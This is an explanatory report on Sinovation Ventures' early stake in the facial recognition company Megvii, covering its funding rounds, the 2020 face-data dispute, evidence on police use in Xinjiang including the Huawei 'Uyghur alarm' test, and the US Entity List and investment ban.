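# Sinovation Ventures and Megvii: facial recognition, surveillance and the US Entity List

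## Sinovation's investment and Megvii's early growth

Megvii is a Beijing company that makes facial recognition software and the cameras and other devices that run it. Its best-known product is Face++, a platform it opened to outside developers in 2012, and many people call the company by that name. Its customers include Chinese police forces. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that cannot be sent goods or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese venture capital firm, was one of Megvii's first backers. It invested in 2013 and 2014 and helped the company find business partners.

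Kai-Fu Lee and a small team started Sinovation in 2009 as Innovation Works. Lee, a computer scientist, had just stepped down as president of Google China and had earlier held senior posts at Microsoft, SGI and Apple, according to Caixin's profile *Kai-Fu Lee*. Sinovation Ventures now reports ten funds, more than $3 billion under management and over 500 companies.

Megvii's three founders, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, were 23 or 24 when they founded the company in Beijing with their own money on 8 October 2011. All three had studied in the "Yao class", an elite computer science programme at Tsinghua University. These details come from Megvii's *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), the prospectus for a planned share sale in Shanghai, which is the fullest public account of how the company raised its money.

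A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. Institutions such as pension funds and university endowments commit money to a fund and become its limited partners. They leave the choice of companies to the firm, which takes a fee and a share of any profit. The fund buys new shares in young companies and can recover its money when a company lists on a stock exchange or someone else buys the shares. Start-ups sell these shares in successive rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, a lead investor usually agrees the price with the founders, and others join on similar terms. Each round adds new shares, so early investors own a smaller fraction of the company, which they hope will become much more valuable.

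### The funding rounds

In January 2013 the founders created a parent company in the Cayman Islands that controls the Beijing firm through contracts instead of owning it, a common arrangement for Chinese technology companies with foreign investors. Less than six months later the parent issued Series A shares for a total of $2.0 million. Sinovation led that round and invested again the following year, joining the venture firm Qiming in a $22 million Series B, as AVCJ, a trade publication on Asian private equity, reported in August 2019. Both investments came before Megvii's first product to earn revenue, Face ID, which appeared in 2015. Face ID does verification, which means comparing a person's face with one stored face to check that they are who they claim to be.

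The later rounds are harder to follow, because sources count them differently. AVCJ counted four. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn Megvii Gears Up for Shanghai IPO* has nine. In its prospectus Megvii listed ten series of shares, which it issued in eighteen batches:

| Series | Issued | Price per share | Sum raised | Likely match in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 2013 | $0.24 | $2.0m | Series A |
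| B and B-1 | August and December 2014 | $1.65 and $1.66 | $21.9m | Series B, "$22m" |
| B+ | April 2015 | $2.73 | $21.9m | usually left out |
| C | December 2016 | $8.79 | $40.5m | usually left out |
| C-1 | July 2017 | $10.42 | $48.0m | usually left out |
| C-2 | October 2017 and February 2018 | $12.29 | $300.0m | Series C, "$460m" |
| C-3 | July 2018 | $12.29 | $166.6m | Series C, "$460m" |
| D | July and August 2018 | $17.02 | $160.0m | Series D, "$750m" |
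| D-1 | January to April 2019 | $28.48 | $590.0m | Series D, "$750m" |

The start and end of the table match the press reports exactly, but matching the middle takes some inference. AVCJ reported a $460 million Series C led by China State-owned Venture Capital Fund, with Ant Financial (the payments affiliate of Alibaba, later Ant Group), the electronics maker Foxconn, the South Korean conglomerate SK, Sunshine Insurance and the investment firm BHR also investing. No single issue in the table equals that sum, but C-2 and C-3 were sold at the same price and total $466.6 million. AVCJ also put the state fund's stake at 11.33% of the company, exactly the fraction represented by the shares Megvii issued for $200 million in February 2018. The reported Series C was therefore most likely C-2 and C-3 combined, which would mean that reports of four rounds leave out or fold in about $110 million from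 the three smaller issues before them. The $100 million sometimes reported for 2016 doesn't exactly match any issue in the table either. Megvii issued $40.5 million of shares that December and another $48 million the following July.

The Series D brought in the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Macquarie and arms of two Chinese state banks, Bank of China and ICBC. The Kuwait Investment Authority holds shares from the 2019 issue that would have cost it about $50 million. Megvii issued the last batch of shares on 30 April 2019, and the press reported the close of the round in May. CNN Business put the valuation at approximately $4 billion, which is consistent with the prospectus, where the last share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence gives $4.09 billion.

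The ten series raised $1.35 billion in total. The round that Sinovation led supplied about 0.15% of that, and the first two rounds together, in which Qiming and perhaps others also took part, supplied less than 2%. Sinovation mattered to Megvii because it invested early, but it was never an important source of capital for the company's expansion. That money came overwhelmingly from Alibaba's group, Chinese state investors and foreign institutions after 2016.

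That expansion was fast, though how fast depends on which accounts one uses. The number of Face ID customers rose from 128 in 2017 to 1,044 in 2018, and sales to cities, including police, grew even faster. Revenue rose from RMB313 million to RMB1.43 billion over the same period, according to figures AVCJ took from the company's Hong Kong filing. Megvii later reported 2018 revenue of only RMB854 million in its Shanghai filing, which implies growth of a bit under threefold instead of more than fourfold.

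Megvii's large losses were partly an effect of its funding rounds. Its investors held preferred shares that let them demand their money back under certain conditions, so the accounts treated those shares as debt. Each time a new round raised the share price, the debt grew on paper and Megvii booked the increase as a loss. Such increases made up 81% of the RMB2.8 billion loss for 2018 in its Shanghai accounts.

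### How much of Megvii Sinovation owned

No exact figure for Sinovation's stake has been found, but AVCJ reported from the Hong Kong filing that Ant held 15.08%, Alibaba's Taobao unit 14.33% and the state fund 11.33%, and that no other outside investor had more than 5%. At a valuation of $4 billion, Sinovation's holding was therefore worth at most $200 million.

The list of the ten largest shareholders in the Shanghai filing, which the Chinese financial data site 10jqka reproduces, gives a tighter limit. Eight of the ten are vehicles of Ant, Alibaba, the state fund, the three founders and the staff share scheme. The other two, China Harvest and Grand Vision Plus, hold only shares that Megvii issued in 2018 and 2019, so neither can hold Sinovation's early investment. The smallest of the ten has 2.72%, so any single Sinovation vehicle with early shares had no more than that, or about $109 million.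 But a firm that invests in two different years may well use two different funds, so 5% remains the safer ceiling for Sinovation as a whole.

Even so, a share that cost 24 cents in 2013 was worth $28.48 on paper at the price of the last round, about 120 times as much. If Sinovation had bought the entire Series A and kept every share, it would have owned 5.9% of Megvii in 2019, which is above the ceiling. So it either shared the round with other investors or later parted with some of its shares.

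Megvii issued 8,500,000 Series A shares, but its lawyers, Fangda Partners, counted only 7,295,181 in *关于 Megvii Technology Limited（旷视科技有限公司）首次公开发行中国存托凭证并在科创板上市的法律意见书* (2021), their legal opinion for the Shanghai listing. At the $1.66 a share that Megvii charged in December 2014, the missing 1,204,819 shares come to within a dollar of $2.0 million. It looks very much like an early holder sold shares around the time of the second round, and the company may have bought them back or turned them into Series B shares for a new owner. These figures don't show who sold. No sale by Sinovation is on public record, and Caixin still described it as an investor in Megvii in September 2020.

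Under the terms in force in 2021, every holder of preferred shares received monthly, quarterly and annual accounts, and could inspect Megvii's books and question its managers. Sinovation had these rights if it had kept its shares, but it could block very little on its own. The founders held 16.8% of the shares but 70% of the votes, because their class of stock carried ten votes a share on most decisions. Business plans, budgets and the appointment of top executives also needed the approval of the directors appointed by Alibaba, Ant and the state fund. Megvii's summary of the agreement lists no such veto for Sinovation.

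Sinovation also had no easy way to cash out. Preferred holders could ask Megvii to buy back their shares at 120% of the issue price if the company had not listed by the start of 2021. This protected those who had bought at $28.48, but a Series A holder would receive only 28 cents a share. An early investor needed a listing or a private buyer to turn its paper gain into cash, and Megvii's attempts to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai both failed.

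### The face data dispute of September 2020

Sinovation's most public trouble over Megvii began on 12 September 2020, when Lee described at a technology forum in Beijing how his firm had helped the company in its early days with more than money. Mo (2020), in *Kai-Fu Lee’s Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition*, reported for Caixin that Lee said Sinovation had helped Megvii seek partners, including Ant and Meitu, which runs a popular selfie app, and that Megvii had collected facial data from these partners. In the version reported in Global Times' *Companies ‘must be open’ about personal data collection* (2020), Lee had himself helped Megvii obtain the data.

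Ant responded the same day. It was preparing a stock market listing that investors expected to value it at $200 billion, so the suspicion that it gave users' facial data to other companies came at a bad time. In a statement that China Banking News quoted at length, Ant denied that data had been shared and said it had never had any contact with Lee about its work with Megvii. It said that Megvii had only licensed image recognition algorithms to Ant, which ran them independently, and that the two companies no longer did such business. Ant remained Megvii's largest outside shareholder. Meitu issued a similar denial.

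News outlets reported Megvii's denial differently. Caixin reported that the company said it would not ask its business partners for user data. Global Times reported that Megvii said it neither stores nor collects personal data from its users. China Banking News quoted a narrower claim, that Megvii had "not actively collected any personal data from end users". That wording does not rule out receiving data through a client, which is what Lee had seemed to describe.

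Lee apologised that day to all three companies for what he called a slip of the tongue. He wrote on the social network Weibo that he had suggested partners to Megvii's team and helped to find them, and that Megvii had supplied those partners with its technology. His "understanding" was that the data had always stayed on the clients' servers. Anita Huang, an operating partner at Sinovation, told Caixin that Lee's remarks were "oversimplified". She said Sinovation had introduced "a number of application partners", which had run Megvii's software on their own machines, and she stated without qualification that the data had never left those machines.

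Lee retracted his claim that Megvii had received face data from its partners, but not that Sinovation had introduced Megvii to them, which the firm confirmed. Sinovation had helped a start-up with little revenue find companies that would use its product. At that stage, this help may have been worth more to Megvii than Sinovation's share of a $2 million funding round.

It is less clear from the public record whether those introductions included one to Ant. Lee named Ant on stage, Ant denied any contact with him, and Huang confirmed to Caixin that introductions were made but did not say to whom. All three statements could be true if someone else at Sinovation contacted Ant.

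The corrected account of the data describes ordinary technical practice. A developer trains facial recognition software on a large collection of pictures, then delivers the finished program, which a client can run without sending back any of its customers' pictures. The four parties who gave this account all had reasons to want the matter closed, and it leaves open where Megvii got the pictures of faces on which it trained its early software. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, told Global Times that no Chinese law at the time clearly prohibited companies from using such data, and that he thought this had helped the country's AI industry grow as fast as it did.

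## How Megvii's technology is used in policing, and the evidence on Xinjiang

Facial recognition software first detects the faces in a photograph or video frame. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Developers train the network on pictures of many people until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The software scores how similar two lists are and reports a match if the score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people it should recognise.

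Phone and payment checks such as Megvii's Face ID use these steps for verification, comparing a face with a single stored face. Police cameras mostly do identification, comparing one face with many stored faces to find out who a person is, and each extra stored face adds another chance of a mistake.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a city's cameras capture 100,000 passers-by a day and software checks each of them against a police list of 10,000 faces. If one in a million of those one billion comparisons gives a false match, the police receive about 1,000 false alerts a day. If 20 people on the list also walk past and the software recognises them all, only about one alert in 50 is correct. By contrast, 100,000 people a day verifying their identity on their phones need only 100,000 comparisons. At the same error rate, there would be a false match about once in ten days, even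 if every one of them were an impostor. Software that works well for payments can still send police after many of the wrong people unless they shorten the list, raise the threshold for a match or check the alerts carefully.

### From phones to city cameras

Megvii launched its first security camera in 2015, the same year as Face ID. Phone-based products brought in 73% of its revenue in 2016 but only 18.9% in 2018, according to AVCJ. AVCJ's *AI risk watching the watchers*, citing the company's Hong Kong filing, reports that City IoT, Megvii's name for its cameras and software for public safety, traffic and building management, grew from about 27% of revenue to about three-quarters over the same period.

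The Taipei Times (2019) reported that Megvii's City IoT sales reached RMB694.8 million in the first half of 2019, 270% more than a year earlier and 73% of the company's revenue. Megvii's systems were in 30 cities in 2016. By June 2019 it had 339 City IoT customers in 112 cities, or 38% of all the cities in China.

These figures cover more than police work, because City IoT also includes traffic management and software for schools and kindergartens. Most of the 339 customers were system integrators rather than police forces or city governments. Integrators combine equipment from several suppliers and install it for a client. Megvii counted the integrator as its customer, even if a police force would operate the system.

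This helps explain why accounts of Megvii's dealings with the police conflict. In Caixin's *Risks Mount for Chinese AI Firm as It Heads for IPO* (2019), an industry expert said nobody had found Megvii working directly with public security bodies. But EqualOcean's *Megvii's Computer Vision AI Technology in 2G, 2B and 2C Segments* reports that the company said it had contracts with police in 32 cities and had helped with more than 5,000 arrests in two years. Both could be roughly right if Megvii counted police projects it supplied through integrators. Bloomberg reported larger numbers, about 10,000 arrests in more than 260 cities, but AVCJ pointed out that 260 cities is hard to reconcile with the 112 in the filing. These arrest counts are all reported without the number of false alerts, so we can't use them to judge how accurate the systems were.

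Police clients received cameras and software that analyses live or recorded video. Such software can check faces against a list and follow a person from one camera to the next by matching faces across feeds. In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) give this contract as an example in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, without naming the facial recognition company involved.

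Megvii said it would not do business with customers who used its technology to violate civil or human rights. But if the customer is an integrator, the promise may not cover the police who operate the cameras. Megvii also warned investors that it could not guarantee its measures against misuse would always work.

### What police contracts do for the companies

Police work may bring a facial recognition company data as well as money. A company that runs software on police video can use that video, or a program trained on it, to build products for shops and offices. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us." Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, who quote this remark without naming the founder, tested whether companies benefit in this way.

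The researchers listed 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found 28,023 public security contracts with at least one of those companies. They couldn't observe how much data each contract provided, so they used the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident in the buyer's prefecture, an administrative area below the province, as a proxy. They called a contract "data-rich" if that number was above the median when the police awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

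They then counted the software products each company registered before and after its first police contract, and compared the change between the two groups. Every company had won a police contract, so the benefits common to such contracts, such as income and reputation, should largely cancel out. Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts produced about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier level. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had shown no clear difference in trend before the contracts.

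This is good evidence that something about working in heavily watched places helps these companies, and data is the most natural explanation. Places with many cameras may also be richer or offer bigger contracts, but the result held when the economists controlled for local GDP, contract size and the tasks involved, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. Still, the study uses the number of cameras as a proxy for data and doesn't trace any police video to a commercial product. The program that sorted products into commercial and government ones was right only about 72% of the time.

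Megvii has a small part in the study. The economists checked their records against its Hong Kong prospectus and found that they contained all 103 software releases listed there. Their estimates are averages over about 900 companies, so they don't show how much Megvii gained. Megvii could plausibly have trained its later software on images from police video, but the study can't establish that it did.

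In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked why police buy the technology and whether it gives them more control. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so they also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, and found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

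The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that normally made unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. The police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer officers and moved towards more skilled desk jobs.

Companies also benefited. In the two years after a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The 48.6% figure is larger than the 20.2% in the earlier study partly because it measures the effect of winning such a contract at all, while the earlier study compared two kinds of police contract.

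The economists inferred the police's motives from the timing of the purchases, and they don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is weaker evidence about Xinjiang than about most of China.

### The police app in Xinjiang

Evidence about Megvii in Xinjiang could show that its software can do something, that someone there bought it, or that police used it on people. A company's software can have a capability without anyone there buying or using it, and much of the confusion about Megvii comes from treating evidence of one of these as proof of another.

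Human Rights Watch made the best-known allegation on 2 May 2019, in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The report describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that gathers personal data on people in Xinjiang and flags some of them for investigation. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has carried out mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there. By credible estimates it held up to one million people in "political education" camps, and the authorities sent some of the people the IJOP flagged to these camps.

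The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. Officers use the app to record details as small as a person's height and the colour of their car. The system flags much lawful behaviour as suspicious, including using WhatsApp or using more electricity than normal. It also identifies people at checkpoints by their identity cards, phones or faces, and can send officers instructions to question, hold or immediately arrest them.

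The first version of the report said the app used Face++ to check whether a person's face matched their identity card photo, and to compare the pictures on two documents. This would have been verification, not crowd scanning. The day before publication, Megvii had told Human Rights Watch that it had no relationship with the IJOP, and the report included this denial. On 27 May, Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again and said its access logs showed that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code.

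Human Rights Watch re-examined the code and published a correction in early June. It said that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and was "inoperable", and that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it had examined. It therefore stopped naming Face++ in its recommendations, but said the recommendations still applied to any company supplying public security technology in Xinjiang.

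Two news reports slightly overstated the correction. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* and Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* both said Human Rights Watch had found that nobody had actively used the code. In the correction, Megvii makes that claim, and Human Rights Watch confirms only that the code didn't work. The difference is small in practice, since code that doesn't work can't match faces.

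The app therefore shows, at most, that someone developing it tried or considered Face++, not that Face++ was sold or used. The developer was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor. Megvii told Bloomberg that it didn't know why its code was in the app. That is believable, because outside developers could add Face++ to an app without Megvii's help. But the correction applies only to one version of the app, from November 2017. It doesn't show who supplied the facial recognition at checkpoints, or whether Megvii had other business in Xinjiang.

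### Megvii's sales in Xinjiang

Megvii said it had other business in Xinjiang. According to Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, a representative said that projects there had brought in about 1% of the company's revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. Megvii gave these figures in October 2019 in reply to the US government, which had put it on the Entity List for being implicated in repression in Xinjiang (Federal Register, 2019). The company argued that there were "no grounds" for listing it.

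One per cent of the RMB1.43 billion in revenue that Megvii originally reported for 2018 is roughly RMB14 million, or $2 million. One per cent of the lower revenue it later reported in Shanghai is about RMB8.5 million. Megvii's statement is the firmest evidence of a sale, because the company had good reason to deny one if it could. But the statement doesn't identify the buyers or the products, and City IoT includes traffic and building systems as well as police cameras. It shows that Megvii sold something for use in Xinjiang, but not that the company helped police there track Uyghurs.

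Megvii's defence has a similar weakness. RMB14 million was only one per cent of its revenue, but it could still pay for a significant system in a single town. Police and others could also have kept using Megvii's products despite the lack of new revenue in 2019, since cameras and software can run for years after the sale.

### The Huawei "Uyghur alarm" test

On 8 December 2020, IPVM, which reviews video surveillance equipment, published more direct evidence of what Megvii's software could do. Its *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) described a test report it had found on Huawei's European website. The report was dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential, but anyone could find it through Google. Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked for comment.

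Huawei and Megvii had tested whether their products worked together. Huawei supplied cameras, servers, storage and its cloud platform, and Megvii supplied software for recognising faces in live video. Huawei checked dozens of what the report called basic functions of Megvii's system, including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. The software also passed a separate test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity.

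IPVM shared the report with The Washington Post, which published its own story the same day. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities, report says* (2020) describes a system that could scan a crowd, estimate each person's age, sex and ethnicity, and send automated alarms to the authorities.

Software that checks faces against a police list looks for particular people, and an alert for anyone else is an error. An ethnicity alarm assigns faces to a category, so when it works as intended it goes off for every Uyghur who walks past, whether or not the police suspect them of anything. Clare Garvie, of the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy and Technology, said in ID Tech Wire's *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities* that tools for classifying people by ethnicity have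 "no positive application".

Huawei confirmed that the test took place but called it "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain and said it got no answer. A week later, Huawei said it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating.

Megvii replied, "Our solutions are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups," but would not discuss the test report on the record. Its statement is about what the products are for, and in it Megvii did not deny that the software had the function in January 2018. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the test report, which treats the alert as a basic function. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's findings "purely slander" and said that facial recognition in China did not target any ethnic group.

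The test report is strong evidence that the system had the alarm function, because it came from Megvii's business partner, which had no obvious reason to invent one, and neither company called the report a forgery. The report doesn't mention any place where the system was running, so it isn't evidence that anyone bought the alarm or that police used it. Huawei offered a Megvii facial recognition product on its online marketplace and noted there that the two companies had completed a joint test, but IPVM couldn't establish that this was the same test or that the product included the alarm.

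Other reports make it more likely that police wanted such a function. IPVM had identified about a dozen Chinese police departments using software that detects Uyghur faces, and noted that The New York Times had named Megvii in April 2019 as one of several companies offering it. Neither point links Megvii's software to a particular police force. The US State Department later mentioned the Uyghur alarm in its annual human rights report, but it cited the December 2020 press coverage, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

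IPVM also found a reason to be cautious about Megvii's assurances. Megvii's Hong Kong prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the company's AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that Megvii had approached him in mid-2019, but that he had declined before the committee was assembled.

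## The Entity List, later US restrictions and the failed listings

The US government put Megvii on the Entity List on 9 October 2019, four months after Human Rights Watch corrected its report on the police app and fourteen months before IPVM published the Huawei test. The best public evidence about Megvii's software appeared after the decision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, added 28 entities in its decision *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Twenty were police bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus below it and a police college. The other eight were companies: Megvii, its facial recognition rivals SenseTime and Yitu, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and two smaller firms, Meiya Pico and Yixin.

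The Bureau listed all 28 for the same reason, writing that they had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It described the police bodies as "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and the companies as "enabling" those activities. For Megvii, it gave only the company's name and two addresses in Beijing, with no product, contract or customer. The entries for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin do include offices in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

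The legal standard is also low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They don't have to publish those facts. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds a company by majority vote. Removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. The law also exempts these decisions from the usual requirement to give notice and invite public comment.

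Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, told staff in an October 2019 letter that the human rights allegations were "ungrounded" in the company's case and that its lawyers were negotiating with the Commerce Department over alternatives. The letter appears in *Chinese face recognition firm Megvii denies report it is mulling delay*, published by the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba, Megvii's largest shareholder, owned. Yin's objection is fair insofar as the published text of the listing gives outsiders no way to check the case against Megvii. But Megvii said it had earned about 1% of its 2018 revenue in Xinjiang, which makes it less convincing to claim that officials had no basis for the allegations.

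### Effects on supplies and sales

The licence requirement covers even ordinary commercial hardware, software and technology, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Commerce Department to Impose Export Ban on Eight Chinese Tech Companies* (2019). Officials presume they will refuse applications, except for a few kinds of goods that they consider case by case, mainly equipment that detects or protects against chemical, biological, radioactive or explosive hazards.

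The licence requirement also applies to re-exports from other countries and to transfers inside China, whether Megvii is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, so a Chinese distributor can't lawfully buy American servers and pass them on to Megvii without a licence. But the Entity List doesn't prohibit Sinovation or anyone else from keeping their shares in Megvii, buying new ones or buying the company's products.

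Megvii expected the restriction to affect its supply of servers. In his letter, Yin wrote that the Chinese industry had "never really had a sense of crisis" about its dependence on American technology, and that rebuilding the supply chain was now "unavoidable". By July 2020 he was telling Yicai Global that the supply chain had recovered. He said Megvii had concentrated on changing its chip suppliers, and that the restriction had little effect on Brain++, its own software for building neural networks. Yin had an interest in reassuring investors, but his account is plausible because replacing a chip supplier is easier than rebuilding core software.

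The best-known measure of the damage is a set of figures that Bloomberg reported in April 2020. Schwartz (2020), in *Megvii fell nearly 28 per cent short on sales targets*, summarised them for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, reporting that revenue grew by 2.7% in the second half of 2019, after more than tripling in the first half, and that sales were nearly 28% below target. Much of the apparent collapse comes from the comparison with 2018 rather than from the Entity List.

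Megvii's City IoT figures for the first half of 2019 imply total revenue of about RMB950 million. If that was more than three times the figure for a year earlier, Megvii earned less than RMB320 million in the first half of 2018. It originally reported RMB1.43 billion for the whole of 2018, so at least RMB1.1 billion came in the second half. Growth of 2.7% on that amount gives at least RMB1.14 billion for the second half of 2019, so Megvii sold more in the half that included the US decision than in the half before.

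Nobody could reasonably have expected revenue to triple again, since that would have required more than RMB3.3 billion in half a year, over twice what Megvii earned in all of 2018. Megvii was already planning for a sharp slowdown. Meeting its sales target would have meant second-half growth of a little over 40% if the target covered only the second half, or about 75% if it covered the whole year.

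The Entity List probably explains some of the gap between growth of 40% to 75% and growth of 2.7%. City projects need servers, and a shortage or a hurried change of supplier could easily have pushed deliveries into the next year. But the US decision took effect only on 9 October, more than halfway through the six months. A company preparing to sell shares may also set an optimistic target. The published figures don't separate these causes, so they can't show how many sales Megvii lost because of the decision.

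Later figures suggest the restriction didn't stop the business from growing. Xu (2021) reported in *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is ‘Groundless,’ Won’t Affect Operations* that revenue rose 91% in the first half of 2021, to RMB669 million. Some of that growth was a recovery from the first months of the pandemic. The total is lower than the RMB950 million for early 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Megvii's Shanghai accounts recorded much less revenue than its Hong Kong accounts for the same year.

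### The Hong Kong application

Megvii had applied to list in Hong Kong on 25 August 2019, six weeks before the US decision. It hoped to raise between $500 million and $1 billion. The day after the US announced its decision, Goldman Sachs, one of the banks working on the share sale, said it was reviewing its involvement. The Entity List rule did not prevent American banks from selling Megvii's shares, so Goldman was probably concerned about its reputation and about what the US government might do next.

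In November Bloomberg reported that Megvii was discussing with its advisers whether to delay its listing while it tried to get off the Entity List. Megvii said the report was untrue, and Yin told staff the company would "firmly carry on". A person who spoke to the South China Morning Post said Megvii was then still answering the exchange's questions and waiting for its listing hearing, at which the exchange's committee decides whether a company may proceed.

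The application lapsed in February 2020 because applications to the exchange expire after six months. TechNode (2020) reported that Megvii had already put off the sale from 2019 to 2020 after extra scrutiny from the exchange, and that the trade war and the protests in Hong Kong had also caused delays. Hong Kong financial media gave a more favourable account, reporting that Megvii had passed its hearing early in 2020 and planned to sell shares after the Lunar New Year holiday, but that the coronavirus outbreak disrupted those plans. Megvii said its plans were still on track and that it was preparing to refile with additional material.

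If Megvii did pass its hearing, the exchange had accepted that a company on the Entity List could sell shares to the public. The US decision would then have delayed the listing without stopping the exchange from approving it. The delay could still have been decisive, because it moved the sale from late 2019 into the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Megvii never filed again, and a possible three-month extension also ran out. In July 2020, Yin told Yicai Global that the company was in no hurry and was considering the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. But Megvii denied mainland reports that it was abandoning Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*.

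### The Shanghai application and the Treasury ban

The investment bank CITIC Securities gave Megvii the "tutoring" that mainland rules require before a company can apply to list, as Song described in *After aborted Hong Kong IPO, AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai's Star*. Megvii applied in 2021. Because its parent company is in the Cayman Islands, Megvii proposed to sell depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in a foreign company and trade on a local exchange. CITIC Securities sponsored the application and promised to compensate investors for losses caused by false statements or serious omissions in its own documents.

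A company listing on the STAR Market needs approval from the exchange and then from the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, which decides whether to register the offering. Megvii passed the exchange's review in September 2021 and hoped to raise about RMB6 billion ($930 million), but the commission never registered the offering.

Three months after the review, the US Treasury applied its investment ban to Megvii and seven other Chinese technology companies. The ban bars Americans from buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. All eight companies were already on the Entity List.

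Unlike the Commerce Department, the US Treasury made a specific allegation. It said in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* that Megvii's Beijing subsidiary had "developed and created customized software" for surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the authorities. The allegation closely resembles what IPVM had found in the Huawei test report a year earlier, and contradicts Megvii's statement that it didn't design or customise its products to target ethnic groups. The Treasury also said that Megvii had exported facial recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan.

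The allegation against Megvii is still narrower than those against some of the other companies. The Treasury said that DJI had supplied drones to Xinjiang's public security bureau, Leon Technology had helped build the IJOP, and a subsidiary of NetPosa had at one point tracked more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. It described what Megvii's software could do but didn't name a police force in Xinjiang that had bought or used it. The Treasury's statement supports the claim that the alarm existed, but it doesn't establish that anyone used it.

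Megvii called the accusations "groundless" and said the ban wouldn't affect its daily operations. The second claim was largely true, because Megvii had no publicly traded securities for Americans to buy or sell. The ban didn't require anyone to give up private shares, including any that Sinovation still held. After a listing, it would have stopped Americans from buying the receipts. Xu suggested the ban might force Megvii to postpone the offering.

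Two of Megvii's rivals listed despite similar restrictions. SenseTime, which the Treasury had added to the same investment list a few days before Megvii, postponed its Hong Kong share sale but completed it by the end of December 2021. CloudWalk, another facial recognition company, was one of the eight companies in the Treasury's announcement, and it listed on the STAR Market in May 2022. The American measures alone can't explain why Megvii failed to list in Shanghai, where most buyers would have been Chinese.

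The application instead stopped and started for three years. The registration process resumed in May 2022, according to Pandaily's *Megvii Resumes Process for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2022). Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams* reports that the process stopped again in March 2023 and that the exchange restarted it that July after Megvii updated its financial information.

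Megvii's attempt to list in Shanghai ended in late 2024. Sun (2024) reported in November that Megvii had begun withdrawing its application because Yin had become chairman of Lifan, a carmaker in Chongqing, and Shanghai exchange rules prevented him from chairing both companies. Strom's article in the trade publication DIGITIMES, *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market*, also reported the cancellation. The conflict between the two posts may explain the timing, but that explanation comes from the press, not the exchange. It also doesn't explain why the regulator had gone more than three years without approving the application. Yin's decision to take a job that conflicted with the listing suggests that he didn't expect approval soon.

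### Why the losses looked so large

Megvii's losses can't have helped its application. Xu reported a net loss of RMB1.9 billion for the first half of 2021 and RMB12.8 billion of losses over the previous three years, and attributed the losses to research spending. This explanation omits the paper losses from the preferred shares, which Megvii recorded as debt.

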